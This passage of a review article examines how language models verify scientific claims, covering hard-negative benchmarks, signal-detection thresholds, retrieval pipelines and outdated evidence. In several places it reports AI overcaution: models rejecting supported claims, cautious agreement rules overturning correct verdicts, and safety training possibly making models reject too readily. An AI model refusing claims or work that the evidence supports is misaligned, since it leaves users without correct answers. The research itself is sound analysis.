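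One of the researchers reviewed 685 of these claims and kept 583, or about 200 per dataset. The researchers call these compositionally infeasible claims, or hard negatives, and compared them with about 200 true claims and 200 ordinary false claims from each dataset. Hard negatives tend to be longer, so the researchers also rewrote some of the ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style. This barely changed the models' accuracy, so length probably doesn't explain the results.

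Some of the published examples don't quite fit the recipe. In the NLI4CT example, a trial admits only Japanese women, and the false claim is that women are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A single line of the trial report refutes this, so the model doesn't have to combine anything. The example tests whether the model checks a less prominent part of the claim.

In the SCITAB example, the altered interpretation is that a method called TVmax is the most accurate in every setting. In the table, a TVmax model scores highest in both settings that include one, and the remaining setting has no TVmax model. The statement therefore goes beyond the evidence, but the evidence doesn't clearly contradict it. The reviewer also saw the planted error while judging each claim, which may have made it easier to agree that the claim was false. A few doubtful labels would matter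 for the smaller differences, since a drop of 5.4 percentage points on NLI4CT is only about 11 claims.

### How often models accept them

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues reported results for eight proprietary models. Each cell gives the percentage of ordinary false claims that the model rejected, then the percentage of hard negatives it rejected.

| Model | NLI4CT | SCITAB | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
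| GPT-5.4 | 94.1, 88.7 | 93.0, 91.0 | 92.5, 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1, 84.7 | 92.0, 82.5 | 84.5, 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1, 76.8 | 88.0, 77.0 | 87.8, 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1, 73.4 | 81.0, 67.0 | 59.2, 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6, 73.9 | 89.0, 74.0 | 87.3, 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6, 82.3 | 91.5, 83.5 | 90.6, 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6, 86.2 | 92.5, 89.5 | 94.8, 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1, 84.7 | 90.5, 87.5 | 91.1, 85.9 |

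Every model did worse on the hard negatives in every dataset. The drop ranged from 2 points for GPT-5.4 on SCITAB to almost 27 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash on SciVer. All of these models are weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

On SCITAB, the gap shrank as the open Qwen3 models got larger. With randomness in the output turned off, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) rejected 86.5% of ordinary false claims but only 27% of hard negatives, a gap of almost 60 points. At 32 billion parameters, the gap was 8 points. On NLI4CT, however, the 32-billion model still had a gap of 20 points, rejecting 93.6% of ordinary false claims and 73.4% of hard negatives.

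In Liu and colleagues' tests on NLI4CT, GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of true claims and only 11% of hard negatives. A model that always used the shortcut should accept both at about the same rate, because the easily checked part is true in both. The results therefore seem to support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the shortcut is the models' default procedure.

We can make a rough estimate of how often a model uses the shortcut by assuming that it otherwise treats hard negatives like ordinary false claims. Let t, h and o be the shares of true claims, hard negatives and ordinary false claims that it accepts. The share of claims on which it uses the shortcut is then

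q = (h − o) / (t − o).

This gives 7% for GPT-5.4 on NLI4CT and 42% for Gemini 3.0 Flash on SciVer, the highest value for any model and dataset in the table. Even these figures may be too high, because a model that tried to check every part but made mistakes when combining facts would produce the same pattern without using any shortcut.

### Missing the facts, or failing to combine them

A model might accept a hard negative because it overlooks a relevant fact, or because it has the facts but doesn't work out what they imply together. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave the eight models increasing amounts of the correct graph along with the original evidence.

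Adding only the observations had no consistent effect. Accuracy on hard negatives stayed flat on NLI4CT, rose slightly on SCITAB and fell on SciVer. Adding the context statements, which combine observations, helped on all three datasets. Adding the interpretations as well brought accuracy close to 100% on NLI4CT and SCITAB, but on SciVer only returned it to its level without the graph. Liu and colleagues suggest that text descriptions of a chart may interfere with reading the chart itself.

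In the drug A example, the observations would be the stroke rates in each group, and a context statement might be "risk fell by 4 points in the older group and by 6 in the younger". Listing the stroke rates again doesn't help models that already have them, but doing the subtraction for them does. This suggests that combining facts is the main difficulty, at least for text and tables.

The gains from the upper layers are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini created each hard negative by altering one context statement or interpretation, so the full graph contains the correct version of the altered statement. Given the full graph, a model only needs to notice that two statements conflict. The near-perfect scores show that models can use a conclusion when they have one, but the weak effect of the observations is better evidence about where they fail.

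### Does a stricter prompt help?

If models fail only because they don't attempt to check every part of a claim, clear instructions should fix the problem. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five prompts. One was neutral, a lenient one said that missing evidence alone was no reason to reject a claim, and a strict one said to reject any claim with an unsupported part. The other two were the lenient and strict prompts with an added instruction to split the claim into parts first.

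Stricter prompts made the model reject more hard negatives, but also more true claims. Even with the strictest prompt, the model was less accurate on hard negatives than on ordinary false claims. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of this kind had a similar effect, making it more likely to reject claims in general but no better at combining facts.

Liu and colleagues also noticed that a stricter prompt moved Gemini 3.0 Flash's results towards those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They infer that the gap between model families reflects different thresholds for accepting a claim, not different reasoning ability.

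### Testing the threshold explanation

Signal detection theory offers a way to test this inference, because it separates how well someone distinguishes true from false items from how readily they reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. For a model, let H be the share of hard negatives it rejects and F the share of true claims it wrongly rejects. Then

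sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that rejects true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means that it leans towards rejecting.

On NLI4CT, Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 86.1% of true claims and rejected 73.9% of hard negatives, which gives a sensitivity of d′ = 1.7 and a threshold of c = 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 75.7% and rejected 86.2%, which gives d′ = 1.8 and c = −0.2. As Liu and colleagues inferred, the two models differ in threshold but hardly in sensitivity. The same calculation for all eight models gives the following values of d′.

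| Model | NLI4CT | SCITAB | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| o4-mini | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With about 200 claims of each kind, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so most of the differences among the newer models could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini is clearly worse on all three datasets. On NLI4CT it accepted fewer true claims than GPT-5-mini (71.3% against 83.7%) and rejected fewer hard negatives (73.4% against 84.7%). Changing a threshold improves one of these figures at the expense of the other, so a different threshold cannot explain why GPT-5-mini is better at both, although it fits the difference between Gemini 3.0 Flash and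 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Small differences in d′ also deserve little weight because the formula assumes that the model's internal evidence is equally spread out for true and false items. If the spreads differ, d′ can change with the threshold even when the model is no better at telling the items apart. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested the corresponding assumption for right and wrong answers to factual questions, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found unequal spread in all 42 conditions. A firmer test would trace the full trade-off for every model by varying the prompt, but Liu and colleagues did this only for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

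The researchers also give two explanations for why the Claude models do well on hard negatives. One is that safety training makes these models reject claims too readily in general. The other is that they check claims more carefully. The evidence for the second comes from a language model that scored the written reasoning on NLI4CT for how thoroughly it checked each part of the claim. On hard negatives, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89 out of 100 and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 85. However, the d′ values fit the first explanation better, and the language model's scores agreed only moderately with a human rater's (a correlation of about 0.47).

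The better threshold depends on how common false claims are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a team screens 100 claims, of which 10 are hard negatives and 90 are true. At the NLI4CT rates, Gemini 3.0 Flash would wrongly accept about 2.6 claims and wrongly reject 12.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrongly accept 1.4 and wrongly reject 21.9. Sonnet would be better only if accepting a false claim were at least eight times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

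### How strict should the standard be?

The full standard is open to dispute. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model with 1 billion parameters to verify claims, and found that its most common mistake on SciFact was overcaution (41% of errors), which they define as demanding explicit evidence for every component of a claim. Liu and colleagues, who include Rao and Callison-Burch, consider a very similar rule correct.

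In one of these errors, the claim began "1,000 genomes project enables mapping of genetic sequence variation", and the abstract discussed such variants without mentioning the number of genomes. The small model rejected the claim, but SciFact's label is "supported". An expert would probably recognise the number as part of the project's name rather than a finding to verify. Anyone applying the full standard first has to decide which words in a claim assert something and how much background knowledge a reader may bring to the evidence.

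Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024) take a more permissive view in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. Their benchmark, RECV, has 1,500 pairs of claims and evidence drawn from Wikipedia, climate debates and rumours on social media. Annotators marked whether each verdict needed deduction, where it follows directly from the evidence, or abduction, where the evidence is incomplete and the reader chooses the most plausible conclusion. For example, one pair matches the claim that climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal with evidence that describes only the seasons on Neptune. RECV labels this claim "supported" because Pluto is near Neptune and probably has similar seasons, but the full standard would reject it.

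Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o made far more errors on the abductive pairs.

| Source of the claims | Average error, deduction | Average error, abduction | Abductive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10% | 32% | 29 |
| Climate claims | 16% | 49% | 102 |
| Social media rumours | 20% | 45% | 36 |

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail at abductive reasoning, but many of the recorded errors may come from caution. The models had to answer "supported" or "refuted", and 88 of the 102 abductive climate pairs are labelled "supported". A model that rejected every claim with incomplete evidence would get at least 86% of these pairs wrong, even though it followed the full standard perfectly.

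This could also explain why writing out the reasoning first made these results worse. On the abductive climate pairs, GPT-4's error rate rose from 21% to 47% when it wrote its reasoning before answering. A model that writes "the evidence discusses Neptune, not Pluto" has identified a real gap, and may then reject the claim. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues observe that models tend to avoid committing to a verdict when evidence is incomplete, but they don't test whether this tendency caused the increase.

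One of their examples of models overlooking part of a claim is less convincing. The claim is that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, and the evidence describes it as a Chinese university in Beijing. All the models answered "supported" because China is a sovereign state, but RECV's label is "refuted". Given basic facts about China, the models' answer is correct. A reader limited to the text might call the evidence insufficient, but nothing in it refutes the claim.

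For a scientific review, it is usually safer to apply the stricter rule and require that the evidence establish the conclusion, because a finding about Neptune doesn't establish one about Pluto. People following breaking news may reasonably want the most plausible answer instead. A benchmark with only two labels cannot record whether a verdict means that the conclusion is plausible or that the evidence establishes it.

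### When a correct rejection has the wrong reason

A model scored on its verdicts gets credit for rejecting a false claim even if its reason is bad. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens in a related task, in which GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to graduate-level science questions. It rejected 75 wrong answers but identified the actual error in only 19 of them, as judged by GPT-5-mini. With a stricter prompt, it rejected 88 wrong answers and identified the error in 24.

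Judging the reasons for a verdict on a scientific claim is harder than judging the verdict itself, because there may be several good reasons, especially when the claim misuses a real study. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) analyses such claims as arguments with a faulty step. Its example is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study found that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus, but only in experiments on cells in a laboratory. To reach the claim, a reader has to assume that the result carries over to patients, which Glockner and colleagues classify as a fallacy of composition.

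A critic could also point out that the study dates from 2005 and concerns an earlier coronavirus, or that it tested a related drug. Any one of these gaps would be enough to show that the study doesn't establish the claim.

### Comparing models' reasons with those of experts

Ghafoor and colleagues allowed for more than one good reason for a verdict in their August 2026 study. They compared three models' explanations of the 84 false claims from MissciPlus with published reviews by experts at the fact-checking site Health Feedback.

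To make the texts comparable, GPT-5 turned each one into a graph by copying passages word for word. Each graph links the claim to the study's context, such as its design and population, then to its findings, then to premises that explain what is wrong with the claim. Each premise leads to one of nine fallacies, such as hasty generalisation or causal oversimplification. The researchers then separated each graph into lines of reasoning, one for each fallacy.

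A model's line of reasoning matched the expert's if both named the same fallacy and their passages were similar in meaning. GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 rated similarity from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as similar.

Lines that didn't match went through two further checks. The first tested whether the study supported each passage. GPT-5 wrote five questions about the passage and answered them once from the passage and once from the full study. One of the researchers then compared the answers. The second check tested whether the reasoning was relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it. The same three models scored relevance and sufficiency from 0 to 2, and the researchers accepted a line only if it received full marks for both.

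These results are for models given the full study and a detailed prompt. The last column includes both lines of reasoning that matched the expert's and those that passed the further checks.

| Model | False claims rejected | Claims with reasoning that matched the expert's | Lines of reasoning examined | Lines accepted in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 32.1% | 158 | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 15.5% | 127 | 80.3% |
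| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 8.3% | 84 | 86.9% |

Opus 4.7 has the highest acceptance rate but rejected the fewest claims. The last column covers only explanations with the expected verdict, so it excludes the many claims that Opus failed to reject.

The gap between GPT-5's two percentages shows that agreement with an expert is a poor measure of whether reasoning is sufficient. In the hydroxychloroquine example, the model found the one fallacy the expert had identified and added another, that the claim left out relevant information. The added line of reasoning passed both checks.

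The strict matching rule probably also understates how similar the models are to the experts. Two explanations could both object that a study used only cells, but GPT-5 might label one a hasty generalisation and the other a fallacy of composition. The fallacies found in different models' explanations of the same claim agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.43 to 0.51.

### How far the acceptance rates can be trusted

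The first check relied heavily on one researcher, who rechecked every passage that failed the automatic questions about whether the study supported it, knowing which model had written it. This raised the share of Qwen3-32B's lines that counted as unmatched but supported by the study from 50% to 81%. Ghafoor and colleagues say that the automatic questions were often too general, so many of these corrections may be right. However, nobody rechecked the passages that had passed, so rechecking could only raise the acceptance rate.

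The second check has a different weakness, because the models under test were also the judges. GPT-5 also built the graphs and wrote the questions, and it may have given higher scores to reasoning that resembled its own. The judges' instructions stated that the correct verdict was "incorrect" and required them to assume that every passage was true. The judges also had to consider whether the same passages could support another verdict, but a judge given the answer may overlook a missing step. Human experts who scored the reasoning without knowing the verdict or the model would provide a better test.

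Because all 84 claims are false, the rejection rate measures only recall. A model that answered "incorrect" to everything would score 100%. The same three models rejected more of the claims, between 77% and 85%, when they saw no study. Their verdicts could therefore rest partly on what they already knew about these health claims.

The prompt's effect looks similar to the change of threshold in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With a short prompt and the full study, GPT-5 rejected 32.5% of the claims. The detailed prompt raised this by 42 percentage points, 37 of which came from claims GPT-5 had labelled "not enough information" with the short prompt. The detailed prompt asked the model to look for findings that the claim had "distorted or exaggerated", and defined "incorrect" to include misrepresenting the study. This may have helped GPT-5 reason better, or only told it which label to use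 for claims that go beyond the evidence. A laboratory study on cells doesn't establish whether a drug cures patients, so "not enough information" was a defensible answer under the usual definitions. Adding true claims to the test would show how many of them models also reject when given the detailed prompt.

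## Retrieved evidence compared with a zero-shot answer

Ghafoor and colleagues gave each model the study behind the claim, whole or as selected passages. Someone checking a new claim usually has to find the evidence first or have a retrieval system find it. Asking the model for a verdict from memory takes less work and avoids the risk of showing it the wrong passages.

### How a retrieval pipeline works

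Before any claims arrive, a program splits the documents into passages and builds an index. The index stores each passage's words and a vector of the kind the Supported Faithfulness Score uses to compare meanings.

The system then searches the index in two ways. Word search, usually with a formula called BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the claim and adjusts for passage length. Meaning search ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the claim's. For the drug A claim, word search would find passages containing the drug's exact name but could miss one about "cerebrovascular events in septuagenarians". Meaning search might find that passage, but it might also return studies of other stroke drugs.

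A hybrid system combines the two rankings. One method rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average,

R = αS + (1 − α)B,

where S is the meaning score, B is the word score and α is the weight on meaning. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use ranks instead. A passage receives 1/(60 + r) from each list, where r is its rank counted from zero. A passage in fifth place on both lists gets 2/64 = 0.031, which beats one in first place on one list and fortieth on the other (1/60 + 1/99 = 0.027).

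Many systems then use a slower model, called a reranker, that reads the claim together with each top-ranked passage and reorders the passages. Pavlíček and colleagues collect up to 40 candidates per search and pass at most eight to the language model that gives the verdict. That model never receives passages dropped in an earlier step.

Claims that need several passages are harder to check. For "The founder of Acme was born in France", an example from Pavlíček and colleagues, a system needs one passage that names the founder, another that names the town where she was born, and a third that places the town in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so some systems let the model read the first results and search again.

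### Does retrieval beat memory?

Studies of retrieval make different comparisons, which answer different questions:

- Comparing memory with retrieved passages shows whether adding a search helps.
- Comparing retrieved passages with ones an expert chose shows how much the search's mistakes cost.
- Comparing an abstract with the full paper shows whether the abstract leaves out something the verdict needs.

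Ai, Wu and colleagues made all of these comparisons in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026). They used 718 claims, such as "CSK directly activates SRC", from five databases in which experts record the accepted findings of a field. The labels therefore reflect the literature as a whole, not one abstract. Models could answer "supported", "refuted" or "uncertain", and "uncertain" never counted as correct.

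The researchers had removed claims that a model could answer from memory from three of the databases, so scores from memory are low there by design. The other two, SIGNOR (101 claims) and ConnectomeDB (305 claims), cover protein interactions and allow a fairer comparison.

| Model and database | From memory: right, uncertain | With five retrieved abstracts: right, uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SIGNOR | 63%, 26% | 66%, 10% |
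| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ConnectomeDB | 53%, 25% | 48%, 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SIGNOR | 59%, 26% | 64%, 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ConnectomeDB | 57%, 21% | 51%, 4% |

The abstracts barely changed how many claims the models got right, but with them the models gave firm verdicts more often, and a larger share of those verdicts were wrong. Sonnet's firm verdicts on ConnectomeDB were right 71% of the time from memory and 55% with the abstracts. Ai and colleagues found that the models gave too many "refuted" verdicts because they treated a lack of support in a few abstracts as a refutation, which amounts to applying the closed-world rule to an incomplete search.

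Across both databases combined, Sonnet judged about 55% of claims correctly from memory, 52% with five retrieved abstracts, and 60% with a single abstract that an expert had chosen. Even the expert's choice helped only a little, perhaps because one paper can't show what a whole field accepts.

A more thorough search helped far more. ProClaim, a system by Ai and colleagues, searches for papers, extracts relevant facts from each one, and records whether each fact supports or refutes the claim. A small trained model then decides whether there is enough evidence to stop searching. With Sonnet, ProClaim was right on 80% of the SIGNOR claims and 78% of the ConnectomeDB claims.

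Much of this gain came from finding better papers. On samples of 40 claims per database, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 63% to 78% on one database and from 70% to 83% on the other, ConnectomeDB, when it read only the abstracts of the papers ProClaim had found instead of answering from memory. Samples this small are noisy. On all of ConnectomeDB, Sonnet's accuracy from memory was 53%, compared with 70% on the sample.

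### What the search's mistakes cost

Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, compared all three kinds of prompt on 7,033 claims about language technology. GPT-4 had extracted the claims from papers and written contradictory versions for the "refuted" label. Both models below date from 2024.

| Model | Claim only | With the source paper's abstract | With a retrieved abstract |
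|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 85.4% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.9% | 80.1% | 70.0% |

The search found the right abstract about 55% of the time. Its results still made Qwen more accurate than it was with no evidence, but they made Llama less accurate. The source paper's title alone raised accuracy to 83% for both models, although a title seldom contains enough to settle a claim. Maab and Yamagishi suggest that the title helps a model recall the paper. If so, some of the improvement attributed to evidence comes from the model's memory.

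The results for Gemma 3 27B are hard to interpret. Adding retrieved context lowered its accuracy from 76% to 72% on the full dataset, but raised it from 71% to 77% on about half the claims. On the other half, accuracy must have dropped from about 82% to 67%, and nothing in the set-up explains why.

Pavlíček and colleagues measured how searching a large collection affects accuracy, using 293 general claims and Qwen 3.5 9B. Accuracy was 65% to 81% when the system searched small stores of evidence that annotators had selected. It fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the system searched the full sources, which included 20.8 million Wikipedia passages.

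On the Wikipedia claims, the loss came from those labelled "not enough evidence". For most of these claims, the small stores contained nothing on the subject, so the right answer was easy. All of Wikipedia probably contains something related to almost any claim, and the model may have mistaken related text for evidence. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims*, Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi (2025) found a similar weakness in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that judged claims against retrieved abstracts. It recognised 86% of the supported claims but only 24% of those that the abstracts could not settle. These were unusually difficult cases, on which an expert and a language model had disagreed.

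Repeated searching did not recover the loss in Pavlíček and colleagues' tests, although it helped in Ai and colleagues'. The two sets of tests used different models, claims and search methods, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered. Small gaps in results mean little in such tests, because 20 verdicts changed when Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 prompts twice.

### Hybrid retrieval and the agreement rule

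In November 2026 Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues reported on an easier search problem, in which the system already has the right source text and only has to pick the five most relevant sentences from it. Every model received the same five sentences, so the study compares ways of judging evidence and does not test whether models do better with retrieved evidence than from memory.

The researchers set the search weights using 166 SciFact claims. With 90% of the weight on meaning and 10% on words, the five retrieved sentences included at least one that annotators had marked as evidence for 94.0% of the claims. Meaning search alone achieved 93.4% and word search alone 92.8%, so the combination succeeded on one more claim than the first and two more than the second. This measure, called recall at five, is lenient because one marked sentence is enough. For drug A, finding the older group's results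 without the younger group's would count as a success.

The main test had 2,035 claims, of which 858 were supported, 152 were contradicted and 1,025 lacked enough evidence. The language models, released between 2023 and 2025, answered zero-shot.

| Model | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 with the agreement rule | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.739 | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 0.673 | 81.1% |
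| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 0.599 | 77.2% |
| Entailment model | 0.316 | – | 37.4% |

Llama was slightly more accurate than Qwen3 but had a lower macro-F1 because it found only 39% of the contradicted claims, compared with Qwen3's 80%.

The scores on this test are difficult to interpret because every contradicted claim comes from SciFact, and every claim with not enough evidence comes from CliniFact, whose claims follow a template. A program could ignore the evidence, recognise the source, and answer "supported" for SciFact and "not enough evidence" for CliniFact. It would get 65% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.41, well above the entailment model. The researchers did not train any model on these claims, so the models are unlikely to have learned this shortcut. But a model that already tended to answer "not enough evidence" for template-like claims would score higher for the same reason.

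The entailment model's poor result also comes almost entirely from CliniFact. It was right 74% of the time on SciFact, about as often as the language models (70% to 78%), but only 27% of the time on CliniFact. In one case, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the model's rule for combining sentences ignores neutral probability, so the remaining 3% produced the verdict "supported". The researchers had tuned this rule on claims that were all either supported or contradicted, so the tuning could not reveal the problem.

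They had hoped to improve on both kinds of model by requiring them to agree. Their rule returned "supported" or "contradicted" only if the entailment model and the language model both gave that verdict, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. The entailment model could therefore change the language model's "supported" and "contradicted" verdicts to "not enough evidence", but could never do the reverse. For Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 right ones. Qwen3 already answered "not enough evidence" too often, including for 34% of the supported claims.

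The rule also treats disagreement between models as a sign that evidence is lacking, but two models can disagree about an abstract that settles the claim. A system that cannot determine which model is right should abstain instead of reporting a lack of evidence. Agreement was informative, because when Qwen3 and the entailment model gave the same verdict, it was right 91% of the time.

Other cautious rules can do similar damage. Pavlíček and colleagues' program changed a firm verdict to "not enough evidence" unless the model had, among other conditions, marked a passage as backing it. In the small stores, their basic system wrongly gave this answer for 34 claims, although the prompt contained all the evidence needed for 33 of them. The model itself had answered "not enough evidence" for 15 of the 33, and the rules had overturned a firm verdict for the other 18. One claim was that Labor Day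 is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this but entered "supported" as its verdict, which the program then changed to "not enough evidence".

### Abstract or full text?

An abstract can leave out a condition that determines whether a claim is true. The abstract for the drug A trial might report only the overall effect and leave the results by age to a table in the paper. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, May 2026) deals with this in two stages. GPT-5.4 first judges the claim from the abstract, and if it answers "supported" or "contradicted", the system stops. Otherwise, the system looks for the full paper, selects the two passages closest in meaning to the claim, and has GPT-4 judge the claim from them.

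The researchers tested it on SCitance, whose claims are sentences that cite a paper. The scores below are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every claim gets exactly one label.

| System | Abstract only | With access to the full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| DeepSciVerify | – | 86.7 |

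DeepSciVerify scored 4.5 points above the best abstract-only model, a difference of about four claims on a test of only 91. Sadeghi and colleagues credit the selective use of full text, but by their own description the single models with full-text access also opened it only when the abstract left them undecided. DeepSciVerify seems to differ mainly in pairing models. On 565 other claims, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough evidence" for 33% of the supported ones, so the system often goes on to the full text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead called 34% of the claims that lacked enough evidence "supported", so it would often have stopped at the abstract too early.

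The system used the abstract to settle 61 of the 91 claims, 57 of them correctly. Of the 30 that went to the second stage, 13 received a correct firm verdict, 7 received a wrong firm verdict, and 10 stayed at "not enough evidence" (9 of them correctly). Some of the 7 wrong verdicts may not be real mistakes, because SCitance's labels describe what the abstract shows. If a paper supports a claim that its abstract leaves open, a correct verdict based on the paper is counted as an error.

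Ai and colleagues' test doesn't have this problem, because their labels come from expert databases. For 200 claims, they gave Sonnet 4.6 the same papers in different forms. It was right on 65% of the claims with abstracts, 70% with full text where available, and 77% with short facts that a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had extracted and marked as supporting or refuting the claim. Full papers seem to contain useful details that abstracts lack, but a model may need help to find them. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026) also lists evidence scattered through long documents as one of the harder cases in practice.

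Access is another limit. Sadeghi and colleagues' system could retrieve the abstract for 95% of 412 cited papers and the full text for 81%.

### Linking each statement to its source

A reader can catch some retrieval mistakes if the system shows where each statement came from. Tan, Li and Gahegan (2026), in *SciTrue*, built a system around this idea, using GPT-4o and a database of over 214 million papers. For each paper it retrieves, SciTrue extracts the most relevant sentence and records several details:

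- whether the sentence supports or refutes the claim, fully or only under certain conditions
- what those conditions are, such as a small sample or a study in mice
- whether the sentence reports a main finding, background or a limitation.

It then writes a summary in which every statement links to a paper. It also gives a verdict and splits the result into smaller claims that a user can compare with the original paragraphs.

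Two annotators compared SciTrue to Perplexity Sonar Pro and GPT-4o with web search on 60 claims with five sources each. The cited source contained the statement attributed to it 96.7% of the time for SciTrue, 74.8% for GPT-4o and 81.0% for Perplexity. SciTrue handled context and assumptions correctly 95.3% of the time, compared with 54.8% for GPT-4o and 51.4% for Perplexity.

The second gap partly repeats the first, because an attribution that failed the factual check automatically failed on context too. Among attributions that passed the factual check, the context rates would be about 99%, 73% and 64%. SciTrue also searches only academic papers, which gave it an advantage on questions about whether a source was scholarly. Its 97.8% score for "overall verdict" measures whether the verdict matched SciTrue's own summary. The claims, such as "School uniforms reduce bullying and misbehaviour",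 had no reference verdicts to compare against, so the test doesn't show how often SciTrue's verdicts are right.

### Missing, conflicting and outdated studies

A summary can describe every paper it cites accurately and still mislead if the search missed papers that disagree with them. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) compares two search systems on SciFact-Open's 279 claims, with 50 papers retrieved per claim. The older system found 34% of the known supporting papers and 47% of the known contradicting ones, while the newer one found 76% and 68%. A disputed claim could look settled or contested depending on the search. The true percentages are uncertain because the list of known papers includes some that these two systems found and automatic judges approved.

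When a search finds evidence for and against a claim, a single verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" hides the conflict. Pavlíček and colleagues let the model answer "conflicting evidence" if it has marked passages on each side. SciTrue instead lists what each source shows, so a reader can see whether the studies differ in their patients or methods.

Sometimes the studies conflict because newer work has overturned older work. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) examined systematic reviews from Cochrane, which updates its reviews as new trials appear. Of 1,535 questions with more than one review, 512 (33%) had changed verdicts. In 2011, for example, the evidence could not show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 review concluded that they may help.

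Eight models from 2023 to 2025, answering from memory, gave the outdated verdict for 32% to 41% of these questions. Vladika and colleagues see this as a sign that the models memorised old findings. But random guessing among the three labels would give the outdated verdict a third of the time, and always answering "not enough evidence" would give it 46% of the time. The result shows more clearly that the models did not know the current verdicts. Adding the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, improved their answers.

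Retrieval can also return an outdated study. Neither keyword search nor semantic search considers a paper's date, and *From Papers to Progress* (2026) points out that the original paper stays unchanged when a later one qualifies its claims. That work concerns software engineering, but the same is true of most journal articles. A system would need to check dates, retractions and later citations separately.

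A model may not fully use the newest evidence even when it is in the prompt. Deng and colleagues similarly found that verdicts often stay the same when the cited evidence is removed. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models updated clinical guidelines covering 1,709 revised recommendations. Every model recognised revisions more often than it fully applied them, and the gap was 20 percentage points even for the strongest model. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised the revision in 91% of its answers and fully applied it in 59%. Telling it to prioritise the revised evidence reduced outdated content and made its answers clinically correct more often, but did not significantly increase how often it fully applied the revision.

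Test labels become outdated too. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system for general claims that searches the web for fresh evidence. When three language models all used that evidence to reach a verdict that contradicted the dataset's label, the researchers traced the conflict to dataset evidence that was out of date or lacked context. A system with better evidence than the annotators had can therefore lose points for a correct verdict.

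## Debate and multi-agent designs compared with a single answer

A model can have the right evidence in its prompt and still misread it, for example by overlooking the younger patients in the drug A trial. Multi-agent designs are meant to catch such mistakes by having several instances of a language model, called agents, assess the same claim. In a debate, the agents exchange arguments over one or more rounds before a vote or a judge decides the verdict. The agents may all be copies of one model, and together they take more computation than a single answer.

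Few studies test debate or multi-agent designs on scientific claims. Of the studies below, only Shin's does, and two others include medical questions. The rest use general claims, exam questions, legal contracts or another model's mistakes.

### Four designs, step by step

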